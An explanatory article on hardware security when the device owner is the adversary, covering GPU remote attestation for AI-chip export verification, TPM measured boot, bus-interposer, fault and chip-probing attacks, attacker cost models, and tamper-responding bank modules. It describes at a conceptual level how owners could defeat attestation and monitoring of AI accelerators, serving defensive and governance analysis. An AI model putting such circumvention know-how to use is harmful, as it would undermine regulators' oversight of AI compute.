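# Hardware security when the device owner is the adversary, from trusted computing to monitored AI accelerators

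## What changes when the owner of the hardware is the attacker

Hardware security is the branch of computer security that covers chips, circuit boards and their enclosures. Most of it protects a device's owner from outsiders, such as a thief who steals a laptop or an intruder who breaks into a server over the network. A smaller part protects devices against the people or organisations that hold them. A games console, for example, has to block copied games even though the player has physical possession of it. A *hostile owner* is a person or organisation that lawfully or physically holds a device and wants to falsify what it reports or bypass what it enforces.

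Security against the hardware's owner now matters for artificial intelligence because governments want to know where AI chips are and what they are doing. An *accelerator* is a chip built for the arithmetic used in training and running AI, such as a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), together with its memory and board. The United States restricts exports of the most capable accelerators to China. Several proposals would add *hardware-enabled mechanisms*, functions built into accelerators to report on, limit or license their use, in support of export controls, domestic regulation or a treaty. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that chip security has historically protected users' privacy, whereas under these proposals the users may be the attackers.

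In the United States the idea is close to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exporters to secure AI chips against diversion, passed a House committee in March 2026. In November, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) described it as part of the negotiations over the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says staff at Nvidia, a leading accelerator maker, told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). This dispute is about whether a company can build the tracking, and leaves open the separate, harder question of whether it would hold against an owner who wants to defeat it.

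### A GPU that reports its firmware to a regulator

Suppose a regulator has approved one version of the firmware (the low-level code that operates a chip) for Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPU, perhaps one that counts the computation the chip performs. The GPU is in a company's data centre in another country. The regulator is the *verifier*, the remote party that must decide whether to believe a device's report. A manufacturer or a treaty body could also be the verifier.

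A photograph of the serial number would be weak evidence for the regulator, because anyone who has seen a serial number can copy it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. In the alleged scheme, inspectors were shown non-working replicas of servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, after the real machines had gone to China. A secret key inside the chip is much harder to copy, because the chip can use the key to respond to a question without disclosing the key. The response includes a digital signature, a number that only the holder of the secret key can compute from a message but that anyone can check with a matching public key.

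Nvidia has published only part of how its GPUs do this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed much of the rest from driver code, patents and experiments on H100s. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique key into each chip's fuses, and only one security processor inside the GPU can read it. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine GPU.

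When the GPU starts, it first runs code from read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite after manufacture. This code uses a key fused into the chip to check the maker's signature on the next piece of code, and runs that piece only if the signature is valid. That piece then checks the one after it, and so on up to the firmware that manages the whole chip. This is called *secure boot*. Nothing runs earlier that could check the read-only code or the fused key, so the rest of the device has to assume that they are correct. Together they form the device's *root of trust*.

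Secure boot controls what runs on the chip but doesn't show the regulator what is running. To provide that information, the GPU computes a hash of each firmware component, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the code changes. This hash is called a *measurement*, and the security chips in personal computers use the same idea. The H100 combines its fused secret with firmware measurements to derive an attestation key, which signs its reports. The fused key signs a certificate for the attestation key. The two keys are equally useful to an attacker, so we can treat them as a single *device key*, the secret unique to each device that it uses to sign its reports.

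In Nvidia's product, software belonging to a cloud customer questions the GPU. With a regulator in the customer's place, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The regulator obtains the GPU's chain of five certificates, which leads from the attestation key up to Nvidia's own root certificate. It substitutes its own copy of the root certificate, since the one it receives has passed through a driver on the owner's machine, and it asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain.
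2. The regulator sends a *nonce*, an unpredictable random number.
3. The GPU returns a signed report that contains the nonce and 64 records of measurements.
4. The regulator checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia has signed. A mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

*Remote attestation* is a signed report from a device to a verifier stating which device it is and what software it runs. The report includes a nonce, a number chosen by the verifier, to stop the owner from recording one good report and replaying it for years. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference design from the Internet Engineering Task Force by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, explains that a matching nonce proves that the device signed the report after the verifier chose the number. It does not prove when the software was measured.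 The measurements may be as old as the last start-up, so the report can still look clean if someone has subverted the firmware while it was running.

Attestation usually comes with a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a processor mode that shields a program from the machine's other software and can attest to that program. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the current arrangement encrypts the program's main memory, under keys that the host's operating system never holds, and the links between processor and GPU and between GPUs. A hospital can rent such a machine and keep its patients' records hidden from the cloud company's administrators.

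How much protection this gives depends on the *threat model*, which states who may attack, with what access and resources, and which attacks the design does not try to stop. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model for the H100 in which the attacker can control the host's operating system, alter traffic to the GPU, try to load other firmware, and even remove the GPU from its slot. It excludes denial of service, because whoever runs the host can always refuse to run the program, and sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the wiring. Both exclusions make sense for the hospital, whose cloud provider has a reputation to lose and little reason to take a GPU apart, but they are poorly suited to a hostile owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that the H100's security features "do not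 protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

### What the owner controls

In ordinary use, the secrets in a machine belong to its owner or the owner's customers, and the owner suffers if they leak, so the owner locks the room, installs patches and reports thefts. A verifier needs the device's reports to be true, and it cannot expect the owner to help with that. The device therefore has to keep its key secret even from the owner. Birkholz and colleagues write that in many cases the user or owner of a device "must not be able to modify or extract keys", since anyone who could do so could forge its reports.

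An owner has more time to attack a machine than an intruder or an insider does. A burglar in a data centre has minutes with it, and a dishonest technician perhaps a night. The owner can work on a GPU in a laboratory for a year or more, even after it is too old to be worth running. Nvidia cannot change a key burned into fuses, so a key that the owner extracts years later still works until Nvidia learns of the theft and revokes the certificate.

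The owner also controls the chip's power, clock and cooling. Briefly disturbing the supply voltage at the right moment can make the chip miscalculate a signature check. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) names this as the most common physical attack on secure boot: the attacker installs altered firmware and disturbs the voltage while the chip is checking its signature. If a chip times a licence by counting its own clock cycles, the owner can leave it idle and save the remaining allowance for later. A chip that erased its keys at the first unusual temperature would also erase them whenever a pump failed, so designers have to allow a range of temperatures, and the owner can experiment within it.

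Every message between the chip and the verifier also crosses the owner's network. The signature prevents the owner from altering a report, but the owner can still delay or discard it, or forward the regulator's question to a genuine GPU in another building and return that GPU's answer.

A company with ten thousand GPUs can afford to ruin fifty while learning how to attack them, whereas someone who attacks another party's server may get only one attempt. An owner can also learn a good deal without opening a chip. Gu and colleagues read the H100's entire main register window, about four million reads, with its protected mode switched on. Nearly all the reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields still gave values, and Nvidia has not documented what those fields do. The finding is not itself a break, but it shows how much one research group could map from a single server with eight GPUs.

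An owner can also switch the device off, and a verifier has to decide how to interpret a device that stops responding. Hardware often fails without any tampering. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's account of training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions. With eight or nine interruptions a day in one cluster, a regulator cannot treat every unresponsive GPU as proof of cheating. A dishonest owner can hide a few tampered devices among the broken ones, or report them lost.

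Finally, nobody in the building works for the verifier. A cloud customer who accepts a threat model that excludes chip-opening attacks is in effect relying on the provider's locked doors and vetted staff to prevent them. These safeguards offer no protection when the provider is the adversary, because the provider controls both.

### Physical attacks and tamper protection

There are four kinds of physical attack. In *observation*, also called side-channel analysis, the attacker infers a secret from the power a chip draws, the time it takes or the electromagnetic waves it gives off while computing. In a *fault attack*, the attacker briefly disturbs the chip's voltage or clock, or exposes it to a laser or electromagnetic field, so that it skips or miscomputes a check. A *bus interposer* is a device placed between two chips to observe or alter the traffic between them. The TEE.fail attack of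 2025 used one to defeat attestation on servers. In *probing and editing*, the attacker opens the chip's package, reads signals from the wiring inside, and cuts or adds connections with a focused ion beam.

O'Gara and colleagues note that the electron microscopes and focused ion beams used in physical attacks are getting cheaper, and that chip factories need the same methods to find faults in their own products, so the tools will not disappear. But chip features are shrinking and the layers of metal above them are multiplying, which makes it harder to find the right wire. A sensible attacker will choose the cheapest method, which need not be physical. Petrie and Aarne also list firmware bugs, badly specified rules that let a forbidden workload pass as a permitted one, stolen authorisation keys, and back doors inserted during design or manufacture.

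There are three kinds of defence against physical attack. *Tamper-resistant* hardware is hard to open. O'Gara and colleagues define it as hardware that costs more to tamper with than some attackers, though not all, can afford. *Tamper-evident* hardware lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone has opened it. *Tamper-responding* hardware acts as soon as it is opened, for instance by erasing its keys. All three ideas are old, but most of the research was on smart cards and other small chips, whereas an accelerator draws hundreds of watts and needs heavy cooling. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists anti-tamper hardware among the field's unsolved problems.

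The protection a verifier needs depends on how much the owner minds being caught. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* gave cryptography a model of a party that is willing to cheat but wants to avoid being caught. They thought this was a fair description of much business, politics and diplomacy. Such a *covert adversary* weighs the chance of exposure against the gain, so the formal definition includes a probability of detection that protocol designers can tune. Petrie and Aarne give Volkswagen's emissions fraud as an example of a company acting this way; dozens of its employees took part. An *overt adversary* cheats openly, like a state that announces it is leaving a treaty and keeps the chips.

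A good seal may be enough against a covert adversary, provided that somebody inspects it and that a broken seal has consequences, but an overt adversary will break it and carry on. Petrie and Aarne therefore argue that tamper evidence is enough to verify what an owner has done, but that guaranteeing what an owner will do later requires a device that disables itself before the attacker can reach the keys or bypass the controls. False alarms do far more harm with a self-disabling device, since each one could destroy a working accelerator.

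### Three tiers of attacker

Ansari objects to treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property of a chip, and sorts attackers into three tiers by what they can realistically do.

Tier 1 consists of commercial firms that want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties. They mostly attack the logic, by altering firmware where secure boot is weak, rearranging workloads to evade a classifier, or exploiting mistakes in licence-validation code. Signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can in principle stop these attacks. Tier 2 consists of well-resourced non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions. They can buy the equipment for side-channel analysis and voltage faults and will use it on selected devices. Tier 3 consists of nation states with semiconductor failure-analysis laboratories, which can edit circuits, probe wiring or reverse-engineer an entire chip.

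For the first two tiers, Ansari asks only that circumvention cost more than compliance. For states, Ansari proposes requiring that an attack leave evidence inspectors can find later, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear material. Ansari considers editing or probing thousands of chips one by one economically implausible even for a state, and worries more about a back door inserted at the factory, which would affect an entire production run.

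Petrie and Aarne are less sure that physical attacks stay small in scale. A state in open breach of a treaty could have thousands of specialists systematically disable the controls on many accelerators. They write that whether this is practical depends on the success rate, the available equipment, and the time and money each modification takes. The disagreement is therefore largely about the cost per device, which a short calculation can make precise.

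### What an attack costs and how far it reaches

Let *F* be the fixed cost of developing an attack, including the laboratory, the staff and the devices ruined in practice. Let *c* be the cost of applying the attack to each further device, *v* the gain from each device opened, and *n* the number of devices. The total cost is *F + c·n* and the total gain is *v·n*. The two are equal at

*n = F / (v − c)*

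and the attack pays above that number, provided that *v* is larger than *c*.

With invented figures of *F* = $10 million, *c* = $1,000 and *v* = $5,000, the break-even point is 10,000,000 / 4,000 = 2,500 devices. An owner of 500 GPUs would spend $10.5 million to gain $2.5 million and has no reason to try. An owner of 10,000 would spend $20 million to gain $50 million.

Doubling *F* moves the break-even point to 5,000 devices, which a large data centre still exceeds. Raising *c* to $4,000 moves it to 10,000, and once *c* reaches *v* the attack never pays, however many devices the owner has. A designer who can choose should therefore focus on making each repetition expensive. Fragile packaging helps, because an attack that wrecks one $30,000 GPU for every ten it opens adds about $3,000 to *c*. Inspection also raises *c* when the owner is covert. A 2 per cent chance per device of a $100,000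 fine adds an expected $2,000, which moves the break-even point in the original illustration from 2,500 devices to 5,000. An overt adversary ignores the fine, so the break-even point stays at 2,500.

The model assumes that each device is worth the same to the attacker, but a state that wants to train a large AI model may gain nothing until it has compromised enough chips for a whole cluster, and it may not measure that gain in money. But Petrie and Aarne observe that one compromised device may be enough to steal a model's weights, while escaping a licensing scheme could mean modifying thousands or millions.

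The value of *c* depends heavily on whether GPUs share a key. If every GPU has its own, an owner who extracts one key can forge only that GPU's reports and has to repeat the laboratory work for the next. A regulator who sees the same key used in two places can also have its certificate revoked without affecting anyone else. If all GPUs of a model share a key, one extraction lets the owner forge reports for all of them, and *c* drops almost to zero. Suppose that opening a chip and reading its key costs $6,000 each time and *v* is $5,000. The attack never pays with separate keys, but with a shared key and the same *F*, it pays from about 2,000 devices. Revoking the shared key would also cut off every honest owner.

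Ansari's argument that chip editing does not scale therefore holds only for designs in which each device has to be opened separately. Each chip must have its own key for that to be true, but this is not enough, because chips still share other things, such as the maker's firmware-signing key. Birkholz and colleagues describe factories that generate device keys outside the chips and then copy them in. Such a factory temporarily holds the keys of every device it makes. A mistake in the read-only start-up code is present in every chip that uses that code, and no update can remove it.

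### Five questions for any device

The same five questions apply to any device in a hostile owner's hands, whether a games console or an accelerator. The answers for the H100 and its regulator illustrate what each question covers.

1. **What does the owner want?** Here, to run firmware of the owner's choosing while the regulator receives reports of the approved version.
2. **Which secret or function must survive?** The device key, and the signature checks at start-up.
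3. **Which attacks did the designers plan for?** Nvidia planned for hostile software on the host and for tampering on the links to the GPU. It did not plan for an attacker who opens the package.
4. **How many devices does one successful attack open?** One, if the attacker extracts a device key; every chip with the same read-only code, if the attacker finds a usable flaw in it.
5. **What happens afterwards?** Nvidia can revoke a single stolen key once somebody notices the theft. A flaw in the read-only code would stay in every chip already sold, and the regulator would have to decide whether to go on believing any of them.

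## The Trusted Platform Module and the personal computer

Personal computers could produce signed reports about their own software long before GPUs could. They do it with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor with its own memory and keys. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body whose early members included Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD, writes the TPM standard. By 2010 as many as 100 million computers and servers contained a TPM, according to a market estimate in CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked*. Microsoft now requires one for Windows 11.

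The module comes in two forms, as Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) explain in *faulTPM*. A *discrete TPM* is a separate chip on the circuit board, connected to the main processor by a bus. A *firmware TPM* is a program that performs the same functions in a trusted execution environment inside the processor. Cheaper laptops often have only the firmware kind.

### Measured boot and the signed quote

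Secure boot refuses to run code without a valid signature. *Measured boot* lets any code run but keeps a record of it. The TPM holds this record in platform configuration registers, which software cannot simply overwrite. Software can only *extend* a register, which means that it sends a measurement and the TPM computes

*R_new = hash(R_old, measurement)*

The TPM hashes the old register value and the measurement joined together. The boot registers return to zero only when the whole TPM resets.

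In a machine with two stages, the process runs as follows:

1. The register starts at 0. The first code to run hashes the main firmware, sends the result *m₁* to the TPM, and only then starts the firmware. The register now holds *R₁ = hash(0, m₁)*.
2. The firmware hashes the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system. It sends the result *m₂* to the TPM and starts the bootloader. The register now holds *R₂ = hash(R₁, m₂)*.

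A small example shows why each stage must measure the next one before running it. Suppose the hash is replaced with a toy rule: multiply the old value by 3, add the measurement, and keep the last two digits. If *m₁* is 41 and *m₂* is 25, the register goes from 00 to 41 and then to 48, since 3 × 41 + 25 = 148. A modified bootloader with a measurement of 26 produces 49 instead. The register already holds 49 when the modified bootloader takes control, and the bootloader can add measurements but cannot delete one. Under the toy rule, it could still restore the expected value of 48 by adding a measurement of 01, because 3 × 49 + 1 = 148. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to find a measurement that does this.

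A computer can use this record locally, by *sealing* a secret so that the TPM releases it only when certain registers hold certain values. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, does this by default with the key that unlocks the disk. The record can also go to a remote verifier, in a signed report called a *quote*:

1. The verifier sends a nonce and says which registers it wants to see.
2. The TPM signs a digest of those registers together with the nonce. Certificates connect the signing key to the TPM's *endorsement key*, which identifies one particular module and for which the manufacturer can issue a certificate. These keys do the work of the device key in a GPU.
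3. The computer sends the quote along with a log that lists every measurement in order.
4. The verifier checks the signature and certificates, then recomputes the register values from the log. If they match the signed values, nobody has altered the log, and the verifier can compare each entry with a list of approved software.

In the toy example, an owner running the modified bootloader might send the log "41, 25". The verifier would compute 48, see that the TPM had signed 49, and reject the report.

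The TPM never examines the code itself. The Trusted Computing Group's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2025) calls it "a passive device controlled by the software running on the computer system". A TPM quote is therefore accurate only if the first code to run measures correctly and the measurements reach the TPM unaltered.

### Which attacks the standard covers

An owner who wants to run one program and report another can either extract the TPM's keys or feed it false measurements. Early versions of the TPM standard dealt mainly with malicious software instead. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Trusted Platform Module* (2009), which the Trusted Computing Group prepared, tells designers to consider every attack that requires running instructions on the platform. The physical attacks it covers are those that fail if the TPM meets the standard's own physical-protection requirements,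 which is close to circular. Its guarantees hold for a module that nobody has modified "by physical means".

The Trusted Computing Group's 2025 protection profile, a document against which laboratories certify products, is stricter about the chip. It says that a physical attacker "may be a hostile user", and it requires the chip to resist tampering as well as leaks through power use, timing and electromagnetic emissions. The chip must resist attackers of moderate capability, one level below the highest in the Common Criteria, the international certification scheme the profile follows. But the profile relies on the rest of the computer to supply accurate measurements, so a TPM can meet every requirement and still sign a false account of what the machine is running.

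### Reading and altering traffic on the bus

The cheapest physical attacks target the connection between the TPM and the processor. In a passive attack, the attacker records the traffic on that connection. When BitLocker relies on the TPM alone, the TPM releases the disk key during start-up without requiring a PIN, and a device attached to the wires can record the key if it crosses the bus unencrypted. This is a serious problem for someone whose laptop has been stolen, but it is of little use to a hostile owner, who can already read the disk and wants to change what the TPM reports.

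To make the TPM record false measurements, the owner needs an active attack. An interposer on the bus can discard the true measurements and send the expected ones instead. The security firm NCC Group built one, TPM Genie, and concluded that it compromised trusted boot on a large number of computers. A talk at the Open Source Firmware Conference, *Protecting TPM Commands from Active Interposers* (2022), put the cost of the equipment needed to attack TPMs in modern servers at less than $30.

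The Trusted Computing Group's *CPU to TPM Bus Protection Guidance* (2023) describes another version of this attack, in which the attacker moves the TPM to a different machine and replays the measurements from a known good start-up so that the TPM releases its sealed secrets. Because the registers would then hold the approved values, the TPM could also sign a quote for software that neither machine was running.

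Each machine needs its own interposer, so each attack compromises only one machine. In the cost model from the previous section, though, *F* is small because the technique is public, and *c* is a cheap device plus some labour. Revocation doesn't help much because no key has leaked. The TPM is genuine and its signature is valid, so the verifier has no stolen certificate to look for.

### Opening the chip and attacking the firmware version

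Christopher Tarnovsky, a former US Army security specialist, showed in *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor* (2010) that an attacker could also get inside a discrete TPM. His target was a leading model from Infineon, then the largest maker of TPMs. He dissolved the package, got through a protective mesh and tapped the chip's internal wiring, where the data travelled unencrypted. He also had to avoid anti-tampering traps in the chip's software.

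The attack took six months to develop and required a microscope that sold for about $70,000, according to LinuxSecurity's *Infineon SLE66 Chip Cracked By Expert At Black Hat Conference*. Tarnovsky told reporters that the attack would work on all Infineon chips with the same design, which included parts for satellite television and the Xbox 360.

Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible and that the risk was manageable, since "you are just attacking one computer". The Trusted Computing Group said it had never claimed that physical attacks were impossible for someone with enough time, equipment, skill and money, as CBS News reported. Both answers are reasonable for a company worried about lost laptops, but less reassuring when the attacker is the owner. An owner who extracted the endorsement key from one TPM could forge that module's reports but no other's, as with a GPU's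 device key.

Firmware TPMs have no exposed bus, so an interposer cannot reach them. They depend on the security of the processor's trusted execution environment, and in 2023 Jacob and colleagues broke the one that AMD used. They used a voltage fault attack on AMD's secure processor to extract a secret unique to the chip. From it they derived the keys that protect the TPM's stored data, which AMD keeps on a separate flash memory chip, and this exposed the TPM's entire internal state. They estimated that an attacker would need two to three hours with the machine. After that, the attacker only has to read the flash chip again to recover any new secrets.

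Jacob and colleagues had a stolen laptop in mind, and they used the attack to unlock disks that BitLocker had encrypted with the TPM alone. If the user adds a PIN, an intact TPM limits how often anyone can guess it, but once an attacker has the TPM's state, the disk's safety depends on the length of the PIN. A hostile owner would be more interested in the seed from which the TPM derives its endorsement key, which is also part of that state, because anyone with the seed can sign quotes as that module. The extracted secret differs from chip to chip, so the owner of a thousand such machines would have to spend a few hours of physical work on each. This would still cost far less than opening a thousand chips under a microscope.

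### Repairs since 2023

Most of the repairs have concerned the bus. The Trusted Computing Group's 2023 guidance proposed encrypting traffic to the TPM with a secret that only the processor's trusted start-up software can use. The secret also stops a module from working normally after someone moves it to another machine. The Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Security* describes how the kernel protects its exchanges with the TPM against snooping and alteration, and a Southern California Linux Expo (2026) talk presented these changes as newly accepted into the kernel. The Linux protections help an owner whose kernel is uncompromised, but an owner who wants to deceive a verifier can install a kernel without them and then has to hide that kernel's measurement.

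The most relevant repair appears in a Trusted Computing Group draft, *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026). According to the draft, a fixed secret fails if the attacker can also replace the start-up firmware, because the altered firmware can misuse the secret. It proposes a second root of trust inside the processor's package, where an interposer cannot reach. This component measures the firmware and derives a key that changes whenever the firmware changes. The processor uses the key to open an encrypted session with the TPM and records the TPM's identity in its own certificate. A verifier could then see which firmware had started and which TPM had received its measurements, and so detect a substitute.

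The draft includes a warning not to design products from it yet. The attacks it excludes from its scope include opening either chip's package, stealing the TPM's seeds or the processor's secret, and exploiting unknown bugs in approved code. The attacks by Tarnovsky and by Jacob and colleagues would both be out of scope.

### Should owners be able to change the report?

When the industry announced trusted computing in the early 2000s, critics worried more about what would happen if it worked than about its weaknesses. In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, argued that the new machines would be more trustworthy for software vendors and the media industry but less trustworthy for their owners. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called trusted computing "treacherous computing" and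 objected in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* that it would make computers obey companies instead of their owners.

Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, accepted much more of the technology. In *Trusted Computing*, Schoen (2003) praised sealed storage and denied that the hardware would stop people from running the programs they liked. He objected to remote attestation, which treats a change the owner makes on purpose exactly like a change made by a virus. Websites could use it to turn away visitors with the wrong browser. Microsoft could use it to lock out Samba, a free program that works with Windows machines because its developers had studied Microsoft's protocols. At the time, users could get around such restrictions by having their software identify itself as something else, but attestation would prevent this.

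Schoen proposed *owner override*, which would let an owner who is physically at the machine tell it to sign a report describing whatever software the owner chose. A virus couldn't do this, so a bank would still learn if someone had tampered with a customer's computer without the customer's knowledge. A company could still check its employees' computers, because the company is the owner. Developers of trusted computing had argued that attestation was voluntary. Schoen replied that people would face heavy pressure to agree, since refusing could cut them off from services they needed.

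Owner override makes a report useless to a verifier who doubts the owner, because the owner can edit it. Suppose one player in ten in an online game cheats, and honest players always send a clean report. If cheaters cannot fake one, a clean report shows that the player is honest. With owner override, cheaters send clean reports too, so a player with a clean report still has a 10 per cent chance of being a cheater, the same as with no report. Schoen conceded that owner override would prevent trusted computing from being used to stop cheating in network games, but argued that its benefits justified this loss.

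The same arithmetic applies to physical attacks. If 10 per cent of players cheat and half of the cheaters can fake a clean report, a player with a clean report still has about a 5 per cent chance of being a cheater. If only one cheater in ten can fake a report, the chance is about 1 per cent. A game company may accept that risk, because most cheaters will not install an interposer.

### Attestation in online games

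Game companies have since adopted the use that Schoen was willing to give up. Battlefield 6, a shooter, resumed strict enforcement of its TPM 2.0 requirement in August 2026, according to taiga's *『BF6』シーズン4アンチチート強化、TPM 2.0の厳格化を再開* (2026). Riot Games' anti-cheat program, Vanguard, normally starts with the computer and runs with deep access to the system. Riot lets players load it on demand instead if their Windows 11 machines pass six security checks, according to Windows Forum's *Windows 11 Anti-Cheat Compared* (2026).

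In October 2026 Epic Games announced a new Linux version of its Easy Anti-Cheat software that relies on remote attestation. Garrett (2026), a Linux security developer, describes the system in *Epic's EAC2 v2 seems fairly easily bypassable* and thinks players could get around it fairly easily. The player's machine must have secure boot switched on. Measured boot records this, along with the keys that secure boot accepts, and the TPM signs the record for a server to check. The server needs to check the keys because a Linux user can modify the kernel, sign it with their own key and still pass secure boot.

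Epic's design causes the harm that Schoen predicted. A player who has built a custom kernel to support an unusual keyboard looks the same to the server as one who has built it to hide a cheat, and Epic would have reason to refuse both. Owner override would let both in, which would harm the other players in the match. Those players have a legitimate interest in whether a stranger's report is true, and no one in Schoen's examples of browsers and file servers has such an interest. Schoen's objection is strongest where a dominant company can choose what software to forbid and its customers have no alternative. It is weaker where the rule is narrow, public and meant to protect third parties, and where someone who refuses loses only access to a game.

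In games, an accurate report may also fail to reveal cheating. Battlefield 6 now bans the XIM and Cronus Zen, adapters that sit between a controller and the machine and alter the player's input. A player can use one on a computer whose firmware, kernel and game are all in their approved state, and the TPM's quote would accurately report that state.

### A quote from the machine that hosts an accelerator

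An accelerator's host is the server that runs the accelerator's driver and sends it work. A regulator might want a quote from the host if, for example, the host also runs the software that logs the accelerator's use. If the measurements were accurate, the quote would show which firmware, bootloader and kernel had started the server. It would also cover the driver and the logging software if they had been measured too.

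Even if nobody had cheated, the quote, like the GPU's own report, would cover only what the machine had loaded, not what happened afterwards. The accelerator's firmware would need a separate report from the accelerator. The quote would also not establish where the server was or how many accelerators it contained, and the owner could move a job to another server the regulator did not know about.

A hostile owner could also falsify the measurements, and on some servers this might not require physical access to each machine. The Trusted Computing Group's 2026 draft notes that programmable chips already sit between the processor and the TPM in some machines, and that an attacker with remote access to those chips might be able to use them as interposers. For an owner with ten thousand such servers, *c* would then fall from the price of fitting a device to roughly the cost of a software update.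 A regulator may also be dealing with a handful of owners who all employ engineers capable of attacking the hardware, whereas a game company deals with millions of players, few of whom will attack their own machines.

The regulator would need to know which TPM belongs with which processor to rule out a substitution. The 2026 draft leaves that decision to the verifier. Server makers can record the pairing at the factory in a platform certificate. Under the draft's design, the processor's own report would reveal a later swap, but an owner able to extract the processor's secret could still forge that report.

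## Bank security modules that erase their keys when opened

A TPM sits inside a computer that its owner can open at any time. Banks use a larger and more expensive device, the *hardware security module*, which is a computer that erases its secrets when somebody breaks into its enclosure. It holds cryptographic keys and uses them on request without revealing them, for example to check the PINs that customers type into cash machines.

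The best-documented example is the IBM 4758, a card that plugs into a server and went on sale in August 1997. *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1998), written by two of the card's designers, describes their goal of a computer that would run its software correctly even while its holder attacked it. One of the paper's examples is electronic cash, where the card acts as a wallet and stores a private key and a balance. Anyone who could copy the key or raise the balance could counterfeit money, and the card's owner has the strongest motive to do so.

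Smith and Weingart decided that the card had to detect an attack and respond to it without human help, rather than rely on tamper evidence. They feared that a skilled attacker could open a card, modify it and reassemble it well enough to fool trained analysts. They also doubted that anyone suitable would inspect it, because the user might be the attacker and the manufacturer might not want the liability for passing a card that later proved to be modified.

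### Mesh, sensors and erasure

The 4758 contained a 66 MHz Intel 486 processor and 4 megabytes of working memory, but only 8.5 kilobytes of battery-backed memory for secrets. This was enough because software could keep a key there and use it to encrypt data stored elsewhere. Erasing the key made that data unreadable.

Several layers of flexible sheet wrap the circuit board like gift paper. Each sheet carries a grid of fine conductors, and a circuit monitors them for breaks, short circuits and changes in conductivity, including accidental contact between layers. The only outside connection is a thin flat cable that leaves between the folds, so the wrapping has no hole for a socket. IBM then embedded the package in a hard resin. The conductors are non-metallic and closely resemble the resin, so they are hard to find, and cutting through the resin without damaging them is nearly impossible.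 A grounded metal shield around the package reduces the electromagnetic signals that an eavesdropper could pick up.

When the circuit detects damage, it connects the secret memory's power supply to ground. This type of memory normally loses its contents without power, so the card can erase them without a working processor. The circuit also isolates the memory's data and address lines, because current through them could preserve the contents. The battery powers both the detection circuit and the memory when the server is off.

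An attacker might try to prevent the erasure instead of avoiding detection. Very cold memory keeps its contents even when its power supply is grounded, so the card erases its secrets before it gets that cold. Ionising radiation has a similar effect, so a radiation sensor also triggers erasure. The card stops working when it is too hot, and erases its secrets if the temperature rises further. It also treats excessive voltage as an attack and filters out irregular clock signals, because manipulating the voltage and the clock are the main methods of fault attack.

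An attacker has to get through every layer, and the layers already passed may still be active. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of getting through each of three layers undetected. The chance of passing all three is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, so the attacker would need about 125 cards on average to open one. In the cost model from the first section, the cost of the ruined cards is included in *c*, the cost of each further device.

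Practice would improve the attacker's odds. With an 80 per cent chance of getting through each layer, the attacker succeeds about half the time and needs only two cards on average. An enclosure therefore keeps *c* high only until somebody perfects a method of getting through it. Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn had warned in 1996 that attackers routinely broke smart cards and other processors sold as tamper-resistant. Smith and Weingart acknowledged the problem, writing that "no provable tamper-proof system exists" and describing physical security as a race between defenders and attackers.

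### Proving that a card is genuine and unopened

Opening the card destroys its keys, so a card that still has its device key is probably intact. A remote party can therefore check the card's signature much as a regulator would check a GPU's. The card generates its key pair inside the enclosure immediately after manufacture, and the private key never leaves. The factory's certificate identifies the card and its software, and means that anything that signs with that key is a real, untampered card.

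The IBM 4758's designers built it so that programs could prove what they were and where they were running, and they considered this proof central to the product. Smith (2002), in *Secure peripheral cards*, complained that IBM marketed the 4758 mainly as a way to speed up cryptography.

The proof fails if software on the card can read the device key. Suppose researchers find a flaw that gives any program full control of the card. IBM sends out a fix, and each card signs a receipt to confirm the installation. If an attacker has already used the flaw to copy the key, the receipt is worthless because the attacker can sign one too.

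Smith and Weingart dealt with this by assuming that all rewritable software on the card might be malicious. They put a counter, which they called a trust ratchet, in a separate small chip. A reset sets the counter to 0 and starts code from read-only memory. Each stage of the start-up raises the counter before passing control to the next, and only another reset can lower it. Each memory page that holds authentication keys has a set limit, and the chip blocks access to the page once the counter passes that limit. By the time the customer's program is running, neither the program nor the operating system can read the keys.

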